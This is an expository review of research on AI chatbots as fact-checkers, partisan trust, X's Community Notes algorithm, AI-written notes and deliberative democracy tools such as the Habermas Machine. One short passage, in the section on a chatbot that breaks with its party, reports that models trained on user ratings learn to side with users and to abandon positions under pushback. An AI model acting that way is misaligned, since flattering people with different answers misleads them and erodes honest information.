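Both chatbots were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account, as professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters had been in earlier research. Republicans were therefore checking posts with chatbots that often rated their own side's posts as inaccurate. Members of both parties also asked more often about posts by Republicans.

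But Grok and Perplexity often differed. When both had rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time, and 13.6 percent of the time one rated it true and the other false, so at least one of them was wrong. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, not far below the 64 percent rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Many posts that people argue about have no answer that all competent judges accept. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, rather than through X, did about as well as the humans, so the way a company sets up a model can matter as much as the model itself.

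Fast-moving news is even harder to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users turning to Grok in June 2025, while people were sharing AI-generated footage of strikes that never happened and presenting old war pictures as new.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The chatbots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks do. When the researchers revealed that a fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded to it differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect, probably because Perplexity has no owner who is famous in politics, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

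### Fact-checkers with a political slant

If each party ends up with its own AI, the parties may still learn the same facts, provided both systems get them right. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…*, built two such systems on GPT-5.1 with live web search. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. The researchers told both to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible.

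The 705 American participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. In the first study, everyone used a left-leaning chatbot for four headlines and a right-leaning one for the other four. In the second, they chose one of the two after seeing examples of the outlets each relied on. There, 89 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot, but only 64 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

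Most people correctly identified a chatbot's political leaning, but the leaning hardly affected how much the chatbot changed their minds. When a chatbot correctly called a headline false, readers' trust in the headline fell by about the same amount whether or not the chatbot shared their politics. The leaning mattered only for true headlines that readers found unwelcome, which gained less trust when the chatbot confirming them seemed politically distant.

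This looks inconsistent with the 28 percent loss that DiGiuseppe and Robison found. One difference is that nobody had warned these participants that the chatbot was biased against them. They saw a list of news outlets and drew their own conclusions. The chatbots also gave a verdict on a headline, with sources, instead of arguing for a policy view. An accusation of bias may do more damage than the bias itself, but that is a guess from two experiments that differed in many ways.

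The worrying result concerns mistakes. The chatbots labelled between 80 and 91 percent of headlines correctly, depending on the study, the slant and whether the headline was true. These are the average changes in trust, on the five-point scale:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study (used both chatbots) | Second study (chose one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | -0.96 | -1.02 |
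| False | False | -0.78 | -0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a right verdict raised it. Participants did somewhat better with false headlines, where a wrong verdict had a third to three-fifths the effect of a right one. They may have been responding partly to what they thought the researchers expected, since they had just spent several minutes using a fact-checking tool, but they still could not reliably tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

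The benefit of such a tool therefore depends almost entirely on its accuracy. With the figures from the first study, a chatbot that is right about 90 percent of true headlines and wrong about the other 10 percent raises average trust in them by

$$0.9 \times 0.93 - 0.1 \times 0.96 \approx 0.74$$

points. A chatbot that is right only half the time leaves average trust where it was, while moving nearly everyone's opinion of each particular headline.

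### A chatbot that breaks with its party

An AI might also earn trust across party lines by not behaving as partisans expect. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. Each person wrote down an opinion on an issue they cared about, then discussed it with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers randomized the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the person.

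They measured hostility between the parties by asking people how warmly they felt towards each, from 0 to 100, and subtracting one answer from the other. The average gap beforehand was 47.5 points. The comparison group talked to a chatbot that came from their own party and agreed with them. People whose chatbot came from the other party but agreed with them ended up with a gap 5.3 points smaller than that group's, mainly because they felt warmer towards the other party. People whose chatbot came from their own party but disagreed with them ended up with a gap 3.1 points smaller, mainly because they felt cooler towards their own party. People's positions on the issue didn't change much. At least four weeks later, most of the effects had gone.

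Both kinds of surprising chatbot also left people with less trust in AI than the agreeable chatbot from their own party did. The gap was about half as large for a chatbot from the other party that disagreed, as people would expect. The researchers had not planned this comparison. It also has no neutral baseline, so part of the difference may be trust that the agreeable chatbot gained by flattery.

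Either way, people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. On a five-point scale, they were 0.8 points less satisfied with a chatbot from their own party when it disagreed with them. A company that trains its model on users' ratings would teach it to take the user's side, and Williams's argument depends on companies resisting that. AI Productivity makes a similar objection, that current models often change their position when a user pushes back. An AI that does this could be popular with both parties while telling them different things.

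### Too much trust

Too much trust in AI is a problem as well as distrust. People often assume that a machine is objective, and research cited by He and colleagues shows that LLMs sound certain even when they are wrong. A nervous witness or a badly printed leaflet gives people some reason for doubt, but a chatbot is as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right.

In an early experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people news headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT. ChatGPT recognised false headlines well, but according to He and colleagues it labelled only 15 percent of the true ones as true. Overall, the fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed dubious headlines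 more when it said it was unsure.

That version of ChatGPT could not search the web, and participants saw pictures of its answers, so they could not question it. The later experiment shows that chatbots with search and access to fact-checking sites are far more accurate. But readers still follow the wrong answers as well as the right ones, and as mistakes become rarer, people will have less reason to look out for them.

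### What calibrated trust requires

Trust in a source is calibrated when people rely on it as much as its accuracy warrants. In the town with lead pipes, suppose that an AI which is right 90 percent of the time says that the water contains lead. One resident was already 80 percent sure of this and another only 20 percent sure, a gap of 60 points. By Bayes' rule, what they should believe afterwards depends on how accurate they think the AI is:

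| How accurate they think the AI is | First resident | Second resident | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think 90% (which is correct) | 97% | 69% | 28 points |
| First thinks 90%, second thinks 60% | 97% | 27% | 70 points |
| Both think 99% | Nearly 100% | 96% | 4 points |

In the middle row, an accurate answer has pushed the residents further apart, although both moved towards it. In the bottom row they almost agree, but they trust the AI too much. They would be just as certain if its answer were one of the 10 percent that are wrong. How far an AI brings people together is therefore a poor measure of whether they trust it the right amount.

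The right level of trust also depends on the question. The chatbots tested before the 2026 midterms rejected most foreign propaganda but often failed to name a voter's congressional district, so a voter would do well to believe them about propaganda and check their answers about districts. A general warning attached to every answer cannot help anyone pick out the bad ones. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the notice that AI can be biased had no detectable effect, which did no harm there because ChatGPT was defending the expert view.

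It would help more if an AI expressed doubt only when it was likely to be wrong. Readers would also have to understand the doubt, which so far they have not done consistently. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT's uncertainty increased people's belief in dubious headlines. In the first study by He and colleagues, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points, while in the second it raised trust in them slightly. If an AI said what evidence was missing, such as a test result the laboratory has not yet published, readers would be less likely to mistake its answer for a yes or a no.

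Opposed parties also need evidence of accuracy from someone other than the company selling the AI or anyone they see as its ally. Each party could choose half the questions in a public test, and the testers could report whether the errors favoured one side. Since professional fact-checkers agree on only 64 percent of disputed posts, the test should begin with questions that records or later events will settle, like registration deadlines, election results and next year's unemployment rate. Nobody in these experiments saw such a track record, so its effect on partisan trust is unknown. But a resident who thinks the AI's owners are on the other side could check its answers about deadlines against the county's notices.

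## Can corrections be designed so that both sides accept them?

The best-tested attempt is Community Notes, the corrections that X users write for each other's posts. X displays a note under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, a method researchers call bridging. Displayed notes earn some trust on both sides, but most notes never appear, including true ones that one side dislikes. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying professional fact-checkers in the United States and adopt a similar system on Facebook and Instagram.

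### How the algorithm chooses notes

Twitter, as X was then called, launched the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes with sources and rate other people's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first a note needed 84 percent helpful ratings, which a large group of like-minded raters could easily supply. In February 2022 Twitter replaced this rule with an algorithm described by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*. It predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$:

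$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating on the whole platform, $i_u$ is how generously this user rates notes, and $i_n$ is how helpful people find this note regardless of their viewpoint. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint by the note's, so it is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the algorithm infers viewpoints by finding the values that best explain the differences in how people vote, so it doesn't need labels for who is liberal or conservative.

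A computer chooses all these values together to make the predictions as close as possible to the real ratings. X displays a note if the note's own term, $i_n$, is at least 0.40 and the note passes further checks.

Suppose someone posts a photograph of clear tap water and writes that the town with lead pipes has nothing to worry about. According to note A, the photograph shows another town. According to note B, the laboratory found lead in most of the homes it tested. Both notes are true. Suppose also that supporters of new pipes have a viewpoint of -1 and opponents have a viewpoint of +1, the average rating is 0.4, and all users are equally generous.

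| | Note A (wrong photograph) | Note B (lead in most homes) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who find it helpful | 45 of 50 | 90 of 90 |
| Opponents who find it helpful | 45 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| All raters who find it helpful | 90% | 92% |
| Note's own term, $i_n$ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note's viewpoint, $f_n$ | 0 | -0.4 |
| Displayed? | Yes | No |

For Note B, the model predicts a rating of $0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1$ from supporters and $0.4 + 0.2 - 0.4 = 0.2$ from opponents, which matches the votes. Both notes would have appeared under the old rule, but the new one keeps Note B hidden because its support comes from one camp, even though a larger share of raters liked it than liked the other note.

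The real calculation also penalizes large values, and it penalizes $i_n$ five times as heavily as the viewpoints. A note therefore gets credit for general helpfulness only when viewpoint cannot explain its ratings. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works as if every note began with about nine average ratings. With $k$ real ratings, Note A's score would be

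$$0.5 \times \frac{k}{k + 9}$$

so it would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40, even with 90 percent approval in both camps.

### Do both sides trust the notes?

The Twitter researchers tested the algorithm by showing people misleading tweets with or without notes. In one survey, notes chosen by bridging made people 41 percent less likely to agree with a tweet, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by the old rule. Both parties also found the notes chosen by bridging more helpful, Republicans by about 10 percentage points and Democrats by about 3. But the researchers had used that survey to pick the algorithm, which tends to make the chosen algorithm look better than it is. In a new survey, which included notes that had scored too low for display, notes made people 26 percent less likely to agree with a tweet, with no significant difference between the parties. Nearly 80 percent of Democrats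 and close to half of Republicans found the notes helpful.

In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, independent researchers Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) compared community notes with plain warning labels. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. The misleading posts carried a label saying that experts had found them misleading, a label saying that other users had, a full note, or nothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert label, 0.57 for the user label and 0.63 for the note. Since people trusted other users slightly less than experts, the gain must have come mainly from the explanation in the note.

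Biden supporters trusted the notes more than Trump supporters did (0.68 and 0.58). The gain from replacing an expert label with a note was smallest, at 2.3 percentage points, when Trump supporters read notes on misleading posts that suited their politics. Raters with different viewpoints had already supported all the notes in this experiment, so notes without that support might do worse.

A correction can also work on people who distrust its source. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' labels reduced the sharing of false headlines by about 25 percent overall, and by more than 16 percent among people with little trust in fact-checkers.

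Bridging may also have changed the volunteers. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared ratings from the months before and after the switch. Contributors split less cleanly into two camps afterwards, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32 to 39 percent. Ten outside evaluators gave higher average scores to notes written after the switch, but with only 160 notes the difference could be due to chance. The platform and its users were also changing in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the algorithm caused these changes.

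### Effects on the spread of misleading posts

Three studies have measured what happens to a post when a note appears:

| Source | Comparison | Effect once the note is visible | Reduction in the post's total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojcik and colleagues | Users randomly shown notes or not | 25–34% less likely to like or repost | Not measured |
| Slaughter and colleagues | 6,757 posts with notes and similar posts without | 46.1% fewer reposts | 11.6% |
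| Chuai and colleagues | Matched posts with and without notes | 61.2% fewer reposts | 14.9% |

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied posts from the spring of 2023. They compared each post that received a note with a combination of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, chosen so that the combination had spread in the same way until the note went up. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a different method on posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and also found that notes reduced spread. The effect on reposts was weaker for political posts and for accounts with many followers. A note also nearly doubled the odds that users would delete their own misleading post.

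The last column is so much smaller because notes arrive late. Chuai and colleagues found that half of all notes took more than 18 hours to appear, while posts had typically received half of their reposts after about 6 hours. They estimate that the same notes would have cut total reposts by 52 percent if all had appeared two hours after the post. Faster notes could therefore achieve far more than slightly more convincing ones.

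### Notes that never appear

Most notes stay hidden. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that, of the notes it analysed that were written since January 2024, 9.4 percent were rated helpful, 3.5 percent were rated not helpful, and 87.1 percent still needed more ratings. According to Laprevotte, Meta's version displays only 6 percent of notes.

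Some notes deserve to stay hidden, but many stay hidden because people stop rating them. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undisplayed notes that had passed every test except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. But 69 percent of the older notes in that third received no further ratings after three days.

Other notes fail because one camp dislikes them, as Note B did. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that accurate notes on politically sensitive subjects often miss the threshold. Notes can also disappear after X has displayed them, more often on high-stakes topics. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in several languages, cites a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that 74 percent of accurate notes on misleading election posts went unpublished. That figure does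 not separate notes that one side rejected from notes that too few people rated.

This drawback is part of the design, because an algorithm that uses only ratings cannot distinguish a true note that opponents dislike from a partisan note that they are right to reject. Requiring agreement keeps out both. Simulations cited by Laprevotte also suggest that an organized minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could abuse this requirement to suppress helpful notes of its choosing.

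Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a note is true, though the notes that appear seem mostly accurate. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that medical professionals judged 97 percent of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. Even a note that X never approves can do harm. Columbia Journalism Review describes a mistaken draft about a video of a "No Kings" protest that spread through screenshots. Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it, and people accused the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation.

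The shortage of ratings looks easier to fix than the political disagreement. Laprevotte proposes comparing each note with those X has already displayed. X would display a note once, in each camp, it had support at least as strong and opposition at least as weak as several of those notes. Applied to 857,256 past notes, this rule would have displayed about 36,000 that X left hidden. Outside raters thought them about as good as the notes that X's algorithm displayed but the rule would not have. Nobody has tried the rule on a live platform, where people might rate differently.

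Community Notes does not help people who wrongly doubt a true post, because X never shows the public the notes in which contributors say a post is not misleading. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts that users had asked X's chatbot Grok to check in early 2026. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51 percent true. Only 3.3 percent of all the posts displayed a note. The absence of a note therefore does not show that a post is accurate, but some readers probably think it does, since labelling some false headlines has made people more likely to believe unlabelled ones.

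### Notes written by an LLM

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write notes, but people still rate them. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested one of these systems for three months from November 2025. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and then an OpenAI model decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system wrote no note for about 36 percent of posts, usually because the post was unlikely to mislead anyone. X labelled the notes as AI-written. The researchers compared 1,614 AI-written notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

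Raters with neutral viewpoints scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was nearly the same among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The researchers conclude that AI notes won more approval across the political spectrum. The simple averages support this, but their model predicts that raters far to the right preferred the human notes. Even so, the AI notes gained approval on the left and in the centre without losing much on the right, a pattern that bridging algorithms reward.

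Thirteen percent of the AI's notes reached the public, compared with 18 percent of human notes. One reason is that the AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had a slightly higher average score than the human notes (0.21 compared with 0.18). When they compared the ratings each person gave to an AI note and a human note, 71 percent of the comparisons were ties, 16 percent favored the AI note and 13 percent favored the human note.

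Raters were more likely to say that the AI's notes had good sources and less likely to call them biased. The AI did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage in identifying AI-generated images and videos. Raters were also more likely to call its notes unnecessary, in many cases because it had corrected a joke.

X's own AI writer now works on a much larger scale. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that it wrote 52 percent of the notes displayed in June 2026. X displayed 86 percent more notes per day on average in September 2026 than in September 2025, just before AI writers arrived.

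X trained this writer to produce notes raters will find helpful. X also deletes the writer's notes when they seem likely to fail based on early ratings, sometimes after only three or four. Both methods save volunteers' time, but they may also teach the system to avoid true statements that one side dislikes. When one system writes half of all displayed notes, its mistakes are more likely to recur across many posts, although raters can still reject them.

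### Has Grok displaced note writing?

Grok, which answers within seconds, became available on X in March 2025. Glauser reports that the number of notes submitted fell substantially at about the same time.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months to see whether it was displacing the notes. Few posts received both a question to Grok and a note, and a question did not make a later note more or less likely. They conclude that Grok complements the notes. But they compared posts, so they could have missed volunteers who stopped writing notes altogether.

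AI-written notes may also be displacing human ones. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human work, and 42 percent of posts with a displayed note had only AI notes. But if the total number of displayed notes rose by 86 percent and people write at most 48 percent of them, the number written by people is now at most $1.86 \times 0.48$, or about 89 percent, of what it was a year earlier. This assumes that June's share still held in September. The fall could be due to Grok's answers, competition from AI writers or volunteers losing interest.

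When users ask Grok whether a post is true, X also counts the question as a sign that the post may need a note and passes popular cases to the AI writers.

### Other ways to earn acceptance

A correction can come from someone on the audience's own side. In 2017 the political scientist Adam Berinsky reported experiments on the rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels". A rebuttal from a Republican politician, who had no political reason to defend the reform, could persuade people regardless of their politics. But messengers from the audience's own side can increase trust in false claims as easily as in true ones. The Americans who gave more weight to their party's endorsement of a ballot measure than to a reason in its favour would presumably have done the same for a bad measure.

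Both sides may be more willing to accept corrections from a politically mixed group, because each side has members in it who could object. In research that Glauser describes, both Democrats and Republicans preferred experts to ordinary people as judges of misleading content. But they considered a jury of ordinary people at least as legitimate as experts if it was large, was politically balanced, and had discussed the case.

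Showing sources also increases trust, but many readers do not check them, which weakens the advantage that sources should give to true claims. In 2025 Yifan Ding and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Links therefore protect readers only if some readers open them and can warn the others, as the raters on Community Notes can. Only 30 percent of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren collected named a source or included a link, so Grok's readers have less to check.

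Admitting uncertainty does not seem to raise trust in either true or false claims, but it usually doesn't lower trust much. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a figure, such as the unemployment rate, reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust more. A laboratory could therefore report a range for the lead in the town's water without losing much trust.

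A source can build a record of past accuracy just by being right, which is not true of the other methods. X already keeps a record for AI note writers. A writer may submit 50 notes a day once the share of its recent notes that succeed, minus the share rated not helpful, reaches 10 percent, and 500 a day once it reaches 20 percent. But this record measures raters' approval instead of accuracy, and ordinary readers never see it.

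People may also ignore someone's good record if that person is on the other political side. In 2019 Joseph Marks and colleagues showed participants how well other people sorted geometric shapes and what their political views were. Participants then chose whose advice to take, with money at stake. They tended to prefer people who shared their politics, even when others were better at sorting shapes. A correction might therefore persuade more people if it showed its author's record but not their politics.

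## Does deliberation produce better-informed decisions, and can AI help?

Deliberation is structured discussion in which participants hear evidence and each other's reasons before they judge, whereas raters of Community Notes judge each note without discussing it. Deliberation changes opinions more than the same facts alone do, but it reaches few people, and governments can ignore the result. AI systems may make it cheaper, but researchers have mostly tested whether these systems help people agree, and much less whether groups that use them get the facts right.

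### How deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies work

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had time to study it. Organizers survey a random sample of the population and then bring the participants together, usually for a long weekend. Beforehand, an advisory committee whose members disagree about the issue checks that the briefing materials are accurate and balanced. Participants discuss the materials in randomly assigned small groups, each with a trained moderator who raises the arguments on both sides without revealing a personal view. The groups also agree on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other. At the end, participants answer the original survey again in private, and the groups do not have to reach a joint conclusion.

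A citizens' assembly also has randomly chosen members who can question experts, but it usually meets over several weekends and then makes a joint recommendation. In both designs, members have more reason to study the issue than ordinary voters, because one voice among 150 has much more influence than one among millions.

### America in One Room

In the best-known deliberative poll, held in Dallas in September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13 (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). All but three stayed to the end. A control group of 844 answered the same survey questions without attending.

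On 26 of the proposals, Democrats and Republicans began far apart, with at least 15 percent of each party at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 10. These are some of the largest changes:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before they apply to stay | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
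| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

Compared with the control group, which hardly changed, the parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals, counting one on which both ended up in favour. They came no closer on a Green New Deal or on expanding oil and gas production. Democrats also felt warmer towards Republicans, by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and Republicans felt warmer towards Democrats by 14.

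When Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues questioned both groups again ten months later, participants had largely returned to their earlier policy views, and no clear effect remained compared with the control group (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). They argue that a government consulting the public wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a fair defence of using deliberation for consultation, but it gives little reason to hope that one weekend will improve a later election.

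Yet participants' votes seemed to differ a year later. Just before the 2020 election, they preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing, and more often knew which party controlled each chamber of Congress.

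The researchers' analysis explains only a small part of the gap. They estimate that changes in policy views during the weekend made participants about 2 percentage points more likely to vote for Biden, or 6 points among people slightly left of centre. The control group was also recruited separately, and although the researchers found few differences between the groups at the start, people willing to spend a weekend discussing policy in Dallas may still have been unusual in ways the surveys did not measure. A difference this large would also give Republicans a reason to suspect the briefing materials, even though experts from opposing sides had checked them.

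### Information or discussion?

Fishkin and his co-authors brought people together instead of mailing them a leaflet partly because they thought information alone tends to backfire among partisans. Later experiments have found that such backfiring is very rare. An experiment in Tanzania gives a better reason for bringing people together.

In 2010 Tanzania discovered natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual economic output. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed about 2,000 adults across the country on what to do with it. Some of them, chosen at random, watched a documentary about gas policy, while others watched it and then deliberated for two days. Both groups learned about the same amount, but only the people who deliberated changed their opinions. The Center for Global Development, which published the study, reports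 that 62 percent of the control group and 65 percent of those who only watched the film preferred selling the gas to using it for cheaper electricity, while opinion changed much more among those who deliberated.

These results fit the experiments in which voters accepted a fact but kept their opinion. People who learn that the country has gas, or that the town has lead in its water, still have to work out what that means for policy, and discussion gives them time and a reason to do so. But the Tanzanian experiment cannot show that talking to other citizens caused the effect, because the people who deliberated also questioned experts and spent far longer on the subject.

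An earlier experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, came closer to isolating the effect of the formal discussions. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* summarizes how 133 residents discussed two local issues, sharing tax revenue between towns and expanding the airport. Half began with one issue and half with the other, so researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had only read the briefing and chatted with other guests. Discussion accounted for most of the change on revenue sharing but had less effect on the airport, probably because, as J-PAL suggests, people had already heard a lot about it. Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some of the largest changes in Dallas were on immigration, which parties fight over every day.

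Deliberation can change people's opinions without improving them. After deliberating, Tanzanians gave more support to independent oversight of gas revenue and to limits on government borrowing, both of which economists often recommend. They still strongly favoured spending the money quickly, which research on earlier oil and gas booms warns against. They also turned against paying the revenue directly to households, which some economists had proposed as a protection against government waste. So they did not simply adopt expert opinion, and there is no independent way to check whether they should have.

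It also matters who gets to discuss the information. Neighbouring Mozambique discovered gas at around the same time. In *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues found that telling only local leaders there about the discovery made them try harder to capture the benefits for themselves. When citizens received the information and deliberated about it, they held leaders to account more, and violence fell.

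### Do discussions make groups more extreme?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that deliberation tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which he calls the law of group polarization. Suppose seven of ten residents at a meeting lean against new pipes. Most of the arguments they hear will be against the pipes, just as groups with hidden profiles mostly discuss what many members already know. Residents who want the others' approval will also hesitate to defend the pipes, and some will adopt a stronger version of the majority's view.

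Defenders of deliberative polls reply that their design weakens both pressures. The briefing materials and moderators supply arguments that the group might not have thought of, and the private questionnaire means that nobody has to please the majority. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, tested this with 21 deliberative polls, which gave them 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured polarization as

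$$P = (\bar{A}_2 - \bar{A}_1) \times S$$

where $\bar{A}_1$ and $\bar{A}_2$ are the group's average opinion before and after discussion. $S$ is 1 if the group began above 0.5 and -1 if it began below. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 has polarized ($P = 0.1$), and one that moves from 0.6 to 0.5 has moderated ($P = -0.1$).

They found no regular polarization, and if anything a slight tendency to moderate. Part of that tendency may be regression to the mean, which could also hide a little polarization. In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues assigned both participants and moderators to groups at random. Groups did not drift towards the view of their initial majority, their male members or their moderator. By contrast, an earlier study of public meetings about oil money in São Tomé and Príncipe found that the discussion leaders largely determined the results.

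Sunstein's warning therefore still applies to ordinary meetings and online groups, which have no balanced briefing and often no moderator. Fishkin co-wrote all the studies of deliberative polls described here and holds the trademark on the method, so tests by independent researchers would be valuable.

### Two assemblies, in Ireland and France

Citizens' assemblies often have only 100 to 200 members and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The 523 people who completed the weekend in Dallas were about one in every 300,000 registered American voters. Everyone else's opinions stay as they were, so an assembly can improve a collective decision only if the government or the public listens to it.

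From 2016, an Irish Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen members and a judge considered, among other subjects, the country's constitutional ban on most abortions. They heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women affected by the ban. In April 2017, 64 percent of the members who voted supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, a more liberal position than many politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee then endorsed much of the proposal, and in May 2018 Irish voters repealed the ban with 66 percent in favour. Campaigners had been working for repeal for years and public opinion was already moving their way, so the assembly probably did not create the majority, though it may have shown nervous politicians that one existed.

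France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had less success. Its 150 members met from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals to cut greenhouse gas emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly through regulations. He immediately rejected three, and his government weakened or dropped many others. At their last session, members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account.

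One difference was the form of the question. Changing the Irish constitution required a referendum, so ministers could not quietly weaken the recommendation once they had agreed to put it to voters. The French convention proposed 149 measures, and ministers and industries could object to each one separately. Of the steps in the town water example, the French convention completed the first seven for its own members but failed at the eighth.

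### The Habermas Machine

Fishkin describes a "trilemma" in which it is hard to have mass participation, political equality and real deliberation together. An election has mass participation and equality, while a citizens' assembly has equality and deliberation. Some researchers hope that LLMs could achieve all three by mediating among very large numbers of people.

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind presented such a system, the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who stressed the importance of communication in reaching agreement. It works as follows:

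1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM reads all the opinions and drafts many statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how much each person would agree with each draft, which gives every person a predicted ranking.
4. The system combines these rankings as if it were counting a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the leading statements.
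5. Members rank the statements themselves and write critiques of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements in the light of the critiques and holds another simulated election. Members rank the results, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question, and members never talk to each other directly. To see how the simulated election works, take five residents and three draft statements about the pipes:

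| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Replace all the pipes | Start with the worst homes | Hand out filters |
| 2 | Hand out filters | Start with the worst homes | Replace all the pipes |
| 1 | Start with the worst homes | Replace all the pipes | Hand out filters |

Only one resident ranks "Start with the worst homes" first. But it beats every other statement by three votes to two in a direct comparison, so it wins under the counting method the researchers used.

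They tested the system with more than 5,700 people in Britain. In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each group also acted as mediator and wrote statements. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. After deliberation through the machine, agreement within groups rose by 8 percentage points on average, about the same as if four people in 100 changed sides on an evenly divided question. These gains are modest, and a professional mediator might have written better statements.

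*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by several of the machine's developers, emphasizes speed and scale more than outperforming human mediators. The machine writes a statement in seconds, while a person takes several minutes and could not combine a thousand opinions. The machine's first statements weighted minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave them more weight.

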